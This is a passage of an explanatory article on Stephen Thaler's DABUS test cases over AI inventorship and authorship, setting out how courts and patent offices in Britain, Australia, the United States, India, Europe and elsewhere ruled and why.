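# Court Cases over AI Inventors and AI Authors: How National Courts Have Ruled and What the Test Cases Achieved

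## What inventors and authors are in law, and how the test cases began

Patent law and copyright law both start with the person who made something, such as the inventor of a device or the author of a picture. Since 2018 Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, has asked patent offices, copyright offices and courts around the world to accept a machine as an inventor or author. He built and owns an AI system called DABUS, which he says came up with a food container and a flashing beacon by itself. The Artificial Inventor Project, a group of lawyers working without pay, runs the cases. Ryan Abbott, a professor of law and health sciences at the University of Surrey in England, leads the group.

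In the UK Supreme Court's *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2023), Lord Kitchin called the British dispute "one of a number of test cases". People bring a test case mainly to get a ruling on a legal question, whatever the thing in dispute is worth. The lawyers were open about this aim. In the university's announcement of the project, *World first patent applications filed for inventions generated solely by artificial intelligence*, Butler (2019) wrote that the applications would make offices, courts and legislatures confront outdated practices.

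### Patents and the inventor

A patent is an exclusive right over an invention, which may be a product or a way of doing something. According to *Frequently Asked Questions* on patents from the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the UN agency for intellectual property, the applicant discloses the technical details to the public. In return, the owner can stop anyone else from making, using or selling the invention, generally for 20 years from the filing date. The owner can sell or license the patent, which applies only in the country or region that granted it. The invention must be new, be capable of industrial use and involve an "inventive step", meaning that a person of ordinary skill in the field would not have found it obvious.

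The right to a patent starts with the inventor. Under Britain's Patents Act 1977, for example, anyone may apply for a patent, but section 7 lets the office grant it only to the inventor, defined as the "actual deviser" of the invention, or to someone whose right to it derives from the inventor. Lawyers call this link to the inventor entitlement, and it is usually short. If an employee designs a hinge at work, section 39 gives the invention to the employer, and the company applies.

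So a patent's owner need not be its inventor. Abbott (2019), in an article for WIPO, pointed out that businesses own most patents, either by contract or because the law passes an employee's invention to the employer. A company can own a patent because it has legal personality, the capacity to hold rights and duties. Human beings have this capacity, and statutes extend it to companies and some other bodies. But a company usually cannot be the inventor. Most jurisdictions require the inventor named to be a natural person, the legal term for a human being. Abbott's explanation is that people should get credit for their work even when somebody else owns the result.

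Section 13 of the British Act gives inventors the right to be mentioned in the patent and requires the applicant to file a statement within sixteen months. The statement must identify whoever the applicant believes to be the inventor and, if that is someone else, indicate how the applicant acquired the right to the patent. If the applicant doesn't file it, the office treats the application as withdrawn. The UK Supreme Court noted that the bar is deliberately low because the office lacks the resources to investigate every claim.

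### Copyright and the author

Copyright covers expression, such as books, music, paintings, films and computer programs. In most countries, according to WIPO's *Frequently Asked Questions* on copyright, it arises automatically without registration, though most countries also keep a voluntary register. It consists of economic rights, which let the owner control copying, performance and adaptation, and moral rights, which commonly include the author's right to claim authorship and to object to changes that could harm the author's reputation. The author is generally the first owner. Here too, employment can change who owns the rights. In some countries the employer holds the economic rights from the start, and in others they pass to the employer automatically.

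The length of copyright also depends on the author. The Berne Convention, the main copyright treaty, requires protection for at least 50 years after the creator's death. CISAC's *Authors' Rights*, a guide from an international body of authors' societies, gives the figure as 70 years for the United States and many European countries. A patent's 20-year term is counted from the filing date, so it doesn't depend on who the inventor is. Copyright ordinarily runs from the author's death, which makes the term hard to apply if the named author is a computer program.

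### Offices and courts

A patent office first carries out a formalities examination, checking that the application is complete and that the applicant has paid the fee. Many offices then carry out a substantive examination, which compares the invention with what others have already done. WIPO's *How to Protect Inventions through Patents* notes that not all offices do this. South Africa's office checks only formalities, so a South African patent is no evidence that anyone found the invention new. The inventor's name counts as a formality, so the dispute over AI inventors could start with the name an applicant entered on a form.

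An office's refusal is an administrative decision about one application. Officials apply the statute as they read it, and the applicant can appeal. A court then decides what the statute means, and the office must follow that reading with later applicants too. In Britain, Thaler lost at every level, before a hearing officer at the UK Intellectual Property Office in December 2019, the High Court in 2020, a divided Court of Appeal in 2021 and a unanimous Supreme Court in 2023. A competitor may also ask a court to revoke a patent that an office has granted.

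### DABUS, the two inventions and the picture

DABUS stands for Device for the Autonomous Bootstrapping of Unified Sentience. Imagination Engines, Thaler's company, describes the system as a swarm of neural networks (programs loosely modelled on brain cells), each holding related memories of words, images or sounds. Controlled disorder makes the networks connect and disconnect. Some form a chain that represents a compound idea, and that chain connects to others that represent the idea's likely consequences. If the consequences include something desirable, the system releases a simulated version of the brain's reward chemicals, which strengthens the whole chain, while chains with bad consequences weaken. Separate filters, which have learned what is normal for the system, pick out anything unusual. The ideas that survive become long-term memories, and a user can then question DABUS about them.

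Thaler had built inventive programs before. He calls the older ones Creativity Machines, and they worked differently: one network generated ideas while another, the critic, scored them and steered the first. In 1996 he used one on a toothbrush. The problem was already half solved, as the company admits, because the machine started from bristles on a handle and varied their number, angle and stiffness. DABUS, the company says, would have started further back. It might have joined hog whiskers to a bamboo stalk and run on to the consequences: scraped teeth, less food, fewer bacteria, no decay. (That is an illustration of the design. DABUS did not invent the toothbrush.)

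Thaler told Xie (2023), in *AI Inventorship*, that DABUS has no training data "per se". He seems to have meant that nobody gives it inputs paired with the desired outputs, since he stated in his British patent papers that it was trained in general knowledge of the field. This is all Thaler's own account, and no court has tested his claim that the machine worked alone. He holds a US patent on the design of the system, issued in September 2019, that names him as the inventor.

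Both inventions are simple objects. The container has a wall with a fractal profile, a pattern of pits and bulges in which every pit on the outside is a bulge on the inside. According to the abstract on the Artificial Inventor Project's *Patent* page, the shape lets several containers lock together, improves grip and helps heat pass in and out. The beacon, which the project calls a "neural flame", pulses about four times a second in an irregular rhythm with gaps. The rhythm is meant to make it stand out from other lights, both to people and to machines that look for anomalies. Butler suggested using it for search and rescue.

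The copyright cases concern *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, a picture of railway tracks running into a portal among green and purple plants. Thaler applied to register it with the US Copyright Office in May 2019, according to the law firm Cline Williams' *Thaler v Perlmutter D C Circuit Upholds Human Authorship Requirement for Copyright* (2025). The Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) records that he named the "Creativity Machine" as sole author and himself as owner. The law firm Sterne Kessler's *Is Copyright Paradise Lost for A Recent Entrance to Paradise* adds that he claimed the picture as a work for hire, the American category under which an employer counts as the author of what an employee makes.

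In the Indian copyright application, Thaler named DABUS as the author. His company firmly distinguishes DABUS from the Creativity Machines, but his side has not always done so. On the British patent forms, he claimed his rights "by ownership of the creativity machine 'DABUS'".

### How the project set up the cases

Abbott's founding team were mostly patent attorneys, including Robert Jehan in London, who argued the British case with him. The Artificial Inventor Project's *Team* page now lists lawyers from countries including Brazil and Saudi Arabia.

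The test cases began in Britain because the UK office can take a preliminary look at whether an invention is new and inventive before it deals with formalities such as the inventor's name. Thaler filed the application for the container on 17 October 2018 and the one for the beacon on 7 November. He stated on the forms that he was not the inventor and named nobody else. The office replied that same month that he had sixteen months to supply a name. It also indicated that both inventions appeared new, inventive and industrially applicable. Thaler did not file the forms that named DABUS until later, on 23 July 2019.

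That order of events left the inventor's name as the only visible obstacle. Abbott wrote in 2019 that the offices had found the other requirements met only as far as they could before publication. In the Court of Appeal's *Thaler v Comptroller* (2021), counsel for the Comptroller-General, who heads the UK office, accepted only that the inventions could be assumed patentable at that stage, before a search of earlier work. The Artificial Inventor Project therefore overstates the result when it now describes both applications as having passed, so that a patent would ordinarily follow.

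In August 2019 the office objected that Thaler had not identified a person. He answered with amended forms stating that he knew of no human inventor, because DABUS had "entirely and solely conceived" the inventions. On 17 September he combined the two inventions in a single international application under the Patent Cooperation Treaty. The treaty lets an applicant file once and then pursue the application in national and regional offices, each of which decides under its own law whether to grant a patent.

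The project expanded from that one filing to 18 jurisdictions. Their offices considered the same two inventions and largely the same stated facts, which makes the results unusually close to a controlled comparison. However, the laws differ in ways that matter. Israel and Austria, for instance, do not require an applicant to disclose an inventor.

With the British forms, Thaler filed a carefully drafted statement of facts, which the High Court quotes at length in *Stephen Thaler v The Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2025). He conceded that a person can sometimes be the inventor of what a machine finds, if that person developed the program to solve a particular problem, chose the data with skill, or recognised that the output was an invention. But he said that he had not built DABUS for any particular problem or trained it on special data relevant to these inventions,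 and that the machine itself had identified what was new and important.

Patent officials do not check whether such statements are true, and the British courts accepted this one. The judges therefore had to decide whether the law allowed a patent when there was no human inventor and, if so, who should get it. Thaler gave up an easier way of seeking a patent to raise that question. Counsel for the patent office told the Supreme Court that nobody would have objected if he had named himself as the inventor. Lord Kitchin added that the outcome might well have been different if Thaler had claimed to be an inventor who used DABUS as a sophisticated tool.

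The judges took the question more narrowly than the project had hoped. The UK Supreme Court said it was interpreting the 1977 Act, not deciding whether inventions by autonomous machines ought to be patentable. In the Court of Appeal, Lord Justice Birss, who would have let the applications proceed, thought the case was mainly about how the patent office should process applications. He called it "an object lesson in the risks of advocacy being distracted by glamour".

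Three positions have come out of these cases and the statutes behind them. Abbott and Thaler hold that the applicant should name the machine as the inventor or author and that its owner should take the patent or copyright, much as the owner of a tree takes its fruit under the property rule called accession. Most courts hold that only a human can be an inventor or author, so an applicant who says no human was the inventor or author gets no protection. The third position credits a person behind the machine, such as the one who prompted it or arranged for the work, even if the machine produced the result. Germany's highest civil court takes this position on patents, and a 1988 British rule applies it to copyright in computer-generated works.

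## The case for naming the machine and giving the right to its owner

Abbott and Thaler name DABUS as the inventor in their patent applications and Thaler as the owner, much as a company owns what its staff invent. They have never asked for DABUS to own anything, and they accept that a machine has no rights and can neither hold property nor transfer it.

### From the machine's work to a patent

Thaler says DABUS both arrived at the shape of the container and picked it out as worth keeping. The Artificial Inventor Project argues that a person who had done this would be the sole inventor, at least under British and American law. By that reasoning, if the machine did the work alone, it fills the inventor's role and no human does.

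The case for naming the machine depends a lot on how independently it worked. In *Thaler v Commissioner of Patents* (2021), Justice Beach of the Federal Court of Australia described how DABUS was trained. People first gave it images and groups of related words ("money", "currency", "bill", "capital"). It then proposed combinations for a human to approve or reject, and ran freely only after that. Even then, somebody had already marked which outcomes, such as pleasure, counted as important. Justice Beach ruled for Thaler but considered the system only "semi-autonomous". The training doesn't make Thaler the inventor of the container, just as a teacher doesn't become the inventor of whatever a pupil later devises. But people did a good deal of preparation before DABUS produced the design it is said to have conceived "entirely and solely".

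The argument then turns to the statutes. The Australian Patents Act doesn't define "inventor" at all, and the British definition, "actual deviser", doesn't mention machines. Abbott and Thaler say that judges should not add an exclusion that the legislature left out. Silence of this kind is weak evidence, because people drafting a law rarely rule out something that nobody has tried. It isn't worthless, though. In the Court of Appeal, Lord Justice Birss was not satisfied that inventive machines were unforeseeable when Parliament passed the British Act in 1977. He mentioned that Edward Feigenbaum had published pioneering work on "expert systems" well before then. (He still held that an inventor must be a person.)

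If no human invented the container, a form that names a human inventor is false. In the United States and Canada, misrepresenting the inventor can lead to criminal penalties. The project also calls it unfair to other inventors. Thaler taking the credit would not harm DABUS, but it would harm human inventors, because he would be claiming the same standing as them for work he didn't do.

In a 2016 law review article that Justice Beach quoted, Abbott imagined someone asking an AI to design a phone battery that lasts twice as long and giving it some publicly available schematics. The AI returns a finished design, perhaps already laid out as a patent application. If the law credits whoever first recognises the result as an invention, the inventor might be an intern at the company or a visitor to the house. This is a good objection to crediting whoever recognises the invention, but a weaker one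 to crediting the person who set the task. Abbott, however, thought that person had also contributed too little to deserve a patent.

The rest of the argument is about incentives. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Commissioner of Patents v Thaler* (2022), the Commissioner argued that a patent cannot encourage an AI to innovate because an AI is not a person. Abbott answers that patents would encourage the people who build and run the AI. He and the project expect these people to develop more inventive systems and to publish results they would otherwise keep as trade secrets. The project's most concrete point is that most of the cost of bringing a drug to market comes from clinical testing, so a company needs protection while it runs the trials, whether a person or an AI found the molecule. The Commissioner complained that nobody had supported these predictions with evidence.

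### The farmer, the cow and the calf

Even if an office had accepted DABUS as the inventor, Thaler would have had to show how the right to the patent reached him, since DABUS could not transfer it. Under section 7 of the British Act, anyone who already owned the whole property in an invention by a "rule of law" when it was made takes priority over the inventor. Thaler said that accession, by which the owner of a thing owns what it produces without any transfer, was such a rule. The project's examples are fruit from a tree, calves from a cow, paintings from a 3D printer, bitcoin from a mining computer and the goodwill of a business.

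He also relied on the principle that the first person to possess an unowned thing becomes its owner. Solicitors Journal's *Can patent protection be obtained for inventions generated by AI?* records his warning that if nobody owns a machine's invention, nobody can stop a stranger from wrongly patenting it.

The British courts rejected the accession argument. Thaler's counsel had to admit in the Court of Appeal that the doctrine had only ever applied to physical things, according to Hogan Lovells' *UK Court of Appeal says AI is not an inventor*. Thaler's side also conceded that it doesn't always cover intangible things, and CMS's *Court of Appeal divided on patent office treatment of AI applications* gives the example of a digital photograph that A takes with B's camera. Lord Justice Arnold called an invention "a piece of information", as Marks & Clerk's *Ain't an inventor* reports, and found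 no rule that gives new information to the owner of the machine that produced it.

In the UK Supreme Court, Lord Kitchin held that DABUS was not an inventor under the Act, so Thaler had no inventor through whom to claim. That was enough to defeat the claim, but he also addressed the doctrine of accession. He accepted that a farmer who owns a cow also owns its calf, but saw "no principled basis" for applying the same doctrine to concepts for new devices and methods.

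Lord Kitchin gave few reasons beyond the difference between physical and intangible things, and that difference alone isn't enough to support his conclusion. The Act already lets a person own an invention from the start. As Lord Justice Birss noted, an employer owns an employee's invention as soon as it exists, without the employee ever holding the right. Birss also imagined a burglar who reads DABUS's output in Thaler's office and patents it in the burglar's own name. Thaler could sue for breach of confidence, and Birss thought it would be odd if the court then had to hold that Thaler had no better claim to the patent than the burglar. He didn't need to decide the point, but he saw no "unsurmountable barrier" to a rule in Thaler's favour. He supposed that nobody had identified such a rule before because the situation had never come up.

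The burglar example shows that Thaler has a better claim than a thief, but a patent is a claim against everybody. A farmer who owns a calf has no right to an identical calf born to a neighbour's cow. With a patent on the container, Thaler could stop a competitor who later designed the same container without having heard of DABUS. Rules about fruit and calves have never given owners that power. The project's intangible examples, bitcoin and goodwill, have the same limit, since owning bitcoin doesn't let anyone stop others from mining more. Lord Kitchin came close to this point when he said the disputed right was a right to apply for a patent, which comes from the Act.

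Accession also gives awkward results when one person owns the machine and another uses it. Thaler built, owned and ran DABUS, so he had no rival, but many people now use AI systems that belong to somebody else. Under the rule for cows, the inventions would go to the company that owns the computers, and a researcher who rented time on them would get nothing without a contract. So the Supreme Court was right that existing property law doesn't give Thaler a patent, but the best reason is how broad a right he wanted. Parliament could still write a rule for machine owners, as it did for employers.

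### The patent in South Africa

South Africa's Companies and Intellectual Property Commission granted the project's first patent in July 2021, with DABUS as the inventor and Thaler as the owner. South African patent law does not define "inventor", and the office accepted the name in its formalities check. British and Australian officials had stopped the application at the same kind of check. Saudi Arabia's office also accepted the application at first but later rejected it.

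South Africa's acceptance of the application form gives this legal theory little support. Jocelyn Bosse, in IPKat's *No take-backs for Thaler on AI inventorship claim* (2025), called the significance of the grant "certainly overblown". Anyone can ask South Africa's Court of the Commissioner of Patents to revoke the patent. According to MoFo Tech's *AI as a Patent Inventor* (2021), one possible ground is that Thaler had no right to apply because he is not the inventor. A judge would have to decide whether owning the machine is enough to give him that right.

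### Justice Beach's ruling in Australia

In February 2021 the Australian patent office treated Thaler's application as lapsed, under a regulation that requires applicants who file through the Patent Cooperation Treaty to name the inventor. Justice Beach set that decision aside on 30 July, four weeks after the hearing, and gave 228 paragraphs of reasons.

Part of Justice Beach's reasoning was grammatical. "Inventor" is an agent noun, and agent nouns such as "dishwasher" and "lawnmower" can refer to either a person or a thing that performs an action. The Commissioner relied on dictionaries, which define an inventor as someone who invents. Justice Beach replied that dictionaries record past usage, and that nobody needed an entry for a thing that invents until such things existed. The usage of agent nouns can change, as it did with "computer", which once meant a person who did calculations.

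Justice Beach also drew on patent law. Australian courts had let the idea of an invention develop along with technology, and he saw little sense in keeping the idea of an inventor fixed. "Why cannot our own creations also create?" he asked. The test for an inventive step depends on a notional skilled person, so it doesn't matter what the inventor was thinking or whether it has a mind at all. The Act's stated object is to promote economic wellbeing through technological innovation, and he thought that refusing patents on good inventions because a machine had made them would work against this. He dismissed the fear that machines would flood the patent office with applications, since a person has to file each one.

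The point about agent nouns shows that "inventor" can describe a machine in English, but not that Parliament used it that way. A few sections of the Act plainly use the word to mean a person. One bars patent office staff from buying and selling patents but makes an exception for the inventor. Justice Beach agreed that the inventor in that section had to be a person, but said this didn't settle the meaning of the word elsewhere in the Act.

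Justice Beach held that only a person can apply for or own a patent, but that it is a fallacy to conclude from this that only a person can invent. Section 15 of the Australian Act allows a grant to the inventor or to someone who "derives title to the invention from the inventor". Justice Beach read "derives" broadly, to mean getting something from a source. Thaler owned and controlled DABUS and possessed its output. In the judge's view, this gave Thaler title as soon as the output appeared, even though DABUS had never owned anything.

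Section 15 also covers anyone who would be entitled to have the patent assigned to them. Thaler might qualify that way too, because if a thief patented the invention, Thaler could demand the patent. On this point Justice Beach compared the machine's output to crops and the young of animals, much as Thaler had. All of this was provisional, because any grant was years away and the court had only to decide whether the application was valid as filed.

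### The reversal

Less than nine months later, on 13 April 2022, five judges of the Full Court of the Federal Court of Australia reversed the ruling in a single joint judgment. Their own reasoning concentrated on section 15 and did not discuss agent nouns. They held that the right to a patent starts with the inventor, and that everyone else the section covers must receive it from the inventor, directly or through others. A machine has no legal identity and cannot assign anything, so nobody can receive the right from a machine inventor.

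The wording of section 15 doesn't settle this on its own. It refers to a person who "is the inventor", which Justice Beach took as a sign that "person" and "inventor" were different ideas. The Full Court later read it as stressing that the inventor is a human being.

The judges found further support in the history of the legislation. The Australian Acts of 1903 and 1952 allowed applications from the "actual inventor", the inventor's assignee, or a deceased inventor's legal representative, none of which fits a machine. When Parliament replaced those Acts, the explanatory memorandum described the people who could get a patent as the inventor or "a person deriving rights from the inventor". The judges found no sign that Parliament had meant to change the older rule. They also cited a 2015 gene patent case in which Australia's High Court described an invention as "something brought about by human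 action".

The history of patent law weakens the idea that "inventor" has always simply described who did the thinking. The English statute of 1624, on which Australian patent law still draws, allowed patents for the "true and first inventor", and courts stretched the phrase to cover people who had merely imported an invention from abroad. These importers were still people, but they were called inventors as a reward, even though they had devised nothing. The Full Court explained that importers had also done the kingdom a service, at a time when travel was dangerous, and that this wider meaning had since disappeared.

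The Full Court also criticised Justice Beach's approach. He appeared to have decided which policy was desirable and then treated it as the purpose of the Act. Several pages of his ruling, on neural networks and drug research, relied on material that was not in evidence.

The reversal meant that, under the current Australian Act, an AI cannot be an inventor and an owner cannot obtain a patent through a machine. It left open whether the law should change. The judges listed questions that needed an answer, including whether to redefine "inventor" and who should then receive the patent, and thought the matter needed attention "with some urgency". They did not reject the idea that Thaler owned what DABUS produced, but considered it irrelevant because the Act requires a human inventor regardless of who owns the output.

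The appeal judges also rejected an assumption that had influenced Justice Beach, that no AI-devised invention could ever get a patent unless DABUS could be an inventor. They said that whether someone is an inventor is a question of law, and that nobody had explored whether a human had invented the container. Thaler's ownership of the source code and the computer might have mattered if the parties had raised it. This weakens the case for naming the machine, which relies heavily on the claim that no human qualifies.

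### The High Court declines to hear the case

Thaler next sought special leave to appeal to the High Court of Australia, the country's highest court. Its judges decide most such requests from written submissions, according to Corrs' *High Court denies special leave in AI inventorship case*, but three of them heard this one in person on 11 November 2022. They were troubled that Thaler and the Commissioner had agreed from the start that Thaler was not the inventor.

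Mark Summerfield's *DABUS Down* (Patentology, 2022) quotes the hearing at length. Justice Edelman said that without submissions on whether a human could be the inventor, "we are groping in the dark". Justice Gleeson asked whether the Commissioner would argue that Thaler was the inventor. The Commissioner's counsel said she couldn't, given the agreed facts. She also objected that Thaler had generated the question himself and that promoting it around the world did not make it a matter of public importance.

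Justice Edelman suggested that Thaler could easily have raised the issue by naming himself as the inventor, which the office could have refused on the ground that the AI was the real inventor. Thaler's counsel answered that this would encourage applicants to state something they did not believe. Summerfield also saw a practical difficulty, because the office would have had no reason to doubt Thaler's claim unless he told it about DABUS.

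The judges refused leave, with costs, because the case was "not the appropriate vehicle" for the questions Thaler wanted to raise. *AI-generated inventions remain unpatentable in Australia for now* (2022), by Allens, the firm that acted for Thaler, explains that timing was part of the problem. The office had rejected the application at the formalities stage, before an examiner would consider who was entitled to the invention. The refusal left the Full Court's ruling in place without endorsing its reasoning. It seemed to Summerfield that, on different facts, the judges might have accepted a human as the inventor of something a machine produced, or even a patent with no inventor at all.

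## The case for human inventors only, as patent courts have put it

In Britain, every judge who considered the question held that an inventor must be a person. Courts in the United States, Japan, Israel and New Zealand agree, as does Australia's Full Court. Some of their reasons depend on a single word in one country's statute, while others depend on how the right to a patent passes from the inventor to the owner, which is much the same in most countries.

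### The word "individual"

Thaler filed his two American applications in July 2019. He wrote in the space for the inventor's last name that artificial intelligence had generated the invention. The US Patent and Trademark Office treated the applications as incomplete and asked for a valid inventor. A federal judge in Virginia upheld that decision in September 2021, and Thaler appealed to the Federal Circuit, which hears American patent appeals. Its 2022 ruling, *Thaler v. Vidal*, is the clearest example of a decision that depended on the meaning of one word, "individual."

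Judge Stark, writing for a panel of three, said the court did not need to consider the nature of invention or the rights of AI systems, which he called "metaphysical matters", because Congress had defined "inventor". Since 2011 the US Patent Act has defined an inventor as "the individual" who invented or discovered the thing in question, or the individuals who did so jointly.

The Patent Act doesn't define "individual". But in 2012 the US Supreme Court, interpreting a different statute, had held that the noun ordinarily means a human being, and that it has this meaning in federal law unless something shows that Congress intended otherwise. The Dictionary Act, a general guide to reading federal statutes, supports this reading. It extends "person" and "whoever" to companies, partnerships and so on, "as well as individuals", which implies that individuals are something else. So Thaler needed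 to show from the Patent Act that Congress had meant more than human beings.

The judges found signs in the Act that an inventor must be human. It refers to an inventor as "himself or herself" and never as "itself". It also requires inventors to swear that they believe they are the original inventor, a statement Thaler had signed on DABUS's behalf. The court found no evidence in the record that an AI can form beliefs, but said it wasn't deciding whether one could.

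The Act's definition of an inventor decides the case, and the pronouns add little. Someone drafting a law in 2011 without considering machines would have written "himself or herself" anyway. The oath is slightly better evidence, but the Act excuses inventors who are dead, incapacitated or unavailable, so a person who can't swear an oath can still be an inventor.

Thaler's best textual reply was that another section of the Act allows a patent to "whoever invents", and "whoever" can include things that aren't human. The Federal Circuit answered that this section is subject to the Act's other conditions, including the definition of an inventor. Thaler also argued that refusing a patent because a machine did the work breaks the rule that how an invention is made doesn't affect whether it is patentable. The court replied that this rule concerns obviousness, not who may be an inventor. It protects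 inventions that people reach by routine testing instead of a flash of genius.

Earlier American cases had already said that only natural persons can be inventors, but they were about companies and states. Those are collective bodies, which act only through their members, whereas DABUS is supposed to have done the work itself. The court said its earlier reasoning hadn't depended on that difference. It could also point to a 2019 ruling by another federal appeals court that "individual" doesn't include animals.

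The judges also rejected Thaler's policy arguments, calling his claims about innovation "speculative". He had argued that excluding machines might violate the Constitution, which lets Congress grant patents to promote the progress of science. They replied that the clause gives Congress a power, which it had used by passing the Patent Act. South Africa's grant of a patent did not change their conclusion, because its patent office "was not interpreting our Patent Act". The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2023.

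This argument is strong in the United States but weaker elsewhere. New Zealand's statute uses the British phrase "actual deviser". India's only excludes people who import an invention or hear of it from abroad from being inventors.

If a statute doesn't use the word "individual", a court must find the human requirement elsewhere. In the UK Supreme Court, Lord Kitchin began with the ordinary meaning of "deviser", which he took to be "a person who devises" something new. Until then, he had been careful to say that DABUS "created" or "generated" technical advances, to avoid prejudging whether it had invented anything. He concluded that DABUS "did not devise any relevant invention", even though the court was assuming that it had produced both designs unaided. That can be right only if devising is, by definition, something people do. The rest of the Act supports his conclusion better.

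### Who could pass the right on

Section 7 of the British Act lists who may receive a patent and adds "and to no other person". Lord Kitchin relied on a 2007 decision in which Lord Hoffmann called this an exhaustive code. A court must first decide who the inventor was, meaning the natural person who came up with the inventive concept. It can then consider whether somebody else has a better claim, which must derive from the inventor.

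If the inventor is a machine, the chain of title has no starting point. DABUS can't be granted the patent itself or sell the right to Thaler, and it isn't his employee. Thaler based his argument from accession on the "rule of law" passage, which doesn't mention a transfer from the inventor. But Lord Kitchin read "the invention" there as an invention devised by a person, so this argument failed too.

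Other parts of the Act support the same reading. An inventor can waive the right to be named on the patent, if the office accepts the reasons. If an inventor's idea leaks through a breach of confidence, the office disregards the leak when it considers whether the invention is new. Two further sections deal with disputes over who is entitled to a patent, before and after the grant. These provisions show that the Act's drafters assumed an inventor could confide in others, give up rights and have a claim that others might dispute, though none of them expressly rules out machine inventors.

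The court then had to decide whether the patent office could stop the applications while checking the forms. Lord Kitchin agreed that an applicant needn't lose a patent over an honest mistake in the statement section 13 requires. But he said an official can reject a statement that is defective on its face, as when applicant C relies on a transfer from A to B, which gives C no right. Thaler had made no mistake about the facts, so the office only had to decide whether owning the machine legally entitled him to the patents, which it did not.

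The Indian Patent Office (2026) made the argument from entitlement more concrete by drawing on section 6 of India's Patents Act 1970, which lets three kinds of people apply for a patent: the "true and first inventor", anyone the inventor has assigned the right to, and the legal representative of an inventor who has died. Neeraj Kumar Meena, the assistant controller who decided the case on 15 April 2026, concluded that an inventor must be able to hold rights, assign them and have someone take over the estate at death, none of which a machine can do.

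At the hearing in March, Thaler's agent said the AI could sign a proof of right if the office wanted one. He added that Thaler owned the source code and the computer and paid to keep them running. Meena replied that owning a machine does not give someone a right to its inventions unless an inventor the law recognises has assigned that right. Thaler had tried something similar in the United States, where he filed a document purporting to assign all of DABUS's rights to himself.

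Meena relied both on the usual meaning of "inventor" as a human being and on related legal terms. An assignee needs somebody who assigns, and a legal representative needs somebody who has died. Borthakur (2026), in *The Thaler Decision in India and the Crisis of Anthropocentric Patent Theory*, is critical of the law but considers this argument one of the most important parts of the order.

The point about death is the weaker half, because a rule for dead inventors covers one thing that may happen to an inventor and doesn't imply that every inventor must be mortal. Justice Palmer made a similar point in the New Zealand High Court's *Thaler v Commissioner of Patents* (2023), about sections of New Zealand's Act that treat the inventor as a person. He said these sections "sit most easily" with human inventors but strictly need not apply to every inventor.

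Assignment is harder to dismiss, because a machine can never apply in its own name and somebody else must acquire the right every time. But this shows only that Thaler cannot get a patent through DABUS. Courts sometimes suggest it also shows that DABUS cannot be an inventor, yet an office could in theory record the machine as the inventor and then refuse the application because nobody was entitled to the patent, which would leave Thaler no better off.

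This reasoning works in any country that gives the right to the inventor first, and most do. Canada's Patent Act, for example, requires the application to come from the inventor or the inventor's legal representative. But Thaler's defeats weren't simply the result of rules requiring applicants to name an inventor. Israel has no such rule, and the right to apply there can come from the law itself, a transfer or an agreement with the inventor. The Tel Aviv-Jaffa District Court still ruled against him on 31 December 2025, according to WIPO's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Inventorship (Update of SCP/37/5)* (2026). The judge thought that a broad literal reading of "inventor" might be arguable, but that the structure of the law made it difficult, if not impossible, and that no policy required it.

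The Indian Patent Office also refused the application because the container was obvious, a reason unrelated to AI. An earlier German document already described cylindrical containers with matching curved surfaces that let one engage with the next. Thaler's agent said the new container differed because its wall was flexible and fractal, so people could join and separate containers repeatedly. Meena answered that flexibility is a normal property of plastic and thin metal, that the fractal profile was just another choice of shape, and that Thaler had supplied no measurements showing that it worked better.

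So in India, winning the argument about DABUS would no longer be enough to get a patent. On the same day, the office rejected a third party's formal opposition to the application. The opponent had argued that an inventor must be human and that Thaler had merely found the design by looking through a machine's output. WIPO records that the office agreed with the opponent about AI inventors in its main order, but held that this wasn't a ground for opposing a patent before grant.

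### Legal capacity

The European Patent Office (EPO), which examines applications for most of Europe, relied more on DABUS's lack of legal capacity. Its Receiving Section refused the applications in January 2020, and its Legal Board of Appeal dismissed Thaler's appeal on 21 December 2021 (J 8/20). The Board held that an inventor named under the European Patent Convention must be a person with legal capacity. Naming the inventor protects that person's rights and shows where the applicant's own right comes from, and naming a machine does neither.

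Thaler's fallback in that case was to name no inventor and claim the patent as the owner and creator of DABUS. The Board rejected this as well, because the Convention gives the right to the inventor or the inventor's successor in title, and by his own account Thaler was neither. The Board also refused to send the matter to the Enlarged Board, the EPO's highest body.

Meena's order has the fullest account of legal capacity. Human beings have it from birth, while companies and associations have it by statute. The Indian Patent Office cited the General Clauses Act of 1897, which includes them in the word "person". Thaler argued that India's Patents Act can't be confined to human beings because it counts the Government as a person too. Meena replied that the Government can own and transfer property, sue and be sued, and that Parliament had expressly included it but had never included a machine.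 He added that a machine, unlike a person, can't be held responsible for a false declaration.

China's patent office reasoned in much the same way when it upheld the rejection of Thaler's application in January 2024. According to WIPO's summary of the decision, naming the inventor settles who has which rights, so the inventor must be someone who can have rights under civil law. In patent law, that means a natural person.

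The obvious reply is that the ability to own something is different from the ability to invent something. If legal capacity were all that mattered, a company could be an inventor. And a scientist who loses legal capacity because of severe dementia after filing for a patent may need someone else to sign the papers, but is still the inventor.

Thaler's lawyer in New Zealand, Clive Elliott KC, went further and said that being an inventor has no legal effect at all, but brings "kudos and the ability to get funding". This is wrong as a general statement, because under a statute like New Zealand's, an inventor who hasn't transferred the right is the person who can be granted the patent. It is nearly true of an employee whose company owns everything from the start.

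The Paris Convention, the main international treaty on patents and trade marks, obliges its members to give inventors the right to be named as such in the patent. In Britain's Court of Appeal, Lord Justice Arnold described this as a kind of moral right and said that only persons can have moral rights. Elliott answered that New Zealand had never been drawn to this French idea. Justice Palmer didn't decide the point, but said he did not discount the possible relevance of moral rights. This is one of the more widely applicable arguments for human inventors, because so many countries have joined the Convention. But the right to be named doesn't by itself define who counts as an inventor.

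Some of what Meena wrote about minds is less convincing. He said AI systems lack volition, intention and consciousness "in the legal sense", although the case contained no evidence about any of these, and a patent doesn't usually depend on the inventor's intentions. He also thought the test for an inventive step presupposes a human inventor, because it asks what would be obvious to a person skilled in the field. But Justice Beach had noted in Australia that this person is imaginary. The same test could be applied equally well to a machine's design.

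No legal system yet treats an AI system as able to hold rights, whatever its patent statute says about inventors. Naming DABUS as an inventor would therefore give first claim on the patent to something that can't make a claim. This remaining argument holds almost everywhere, but it defeats Thaler only because patent law also requires him to get the right to the patent from the inventor.

### A question for the legislature

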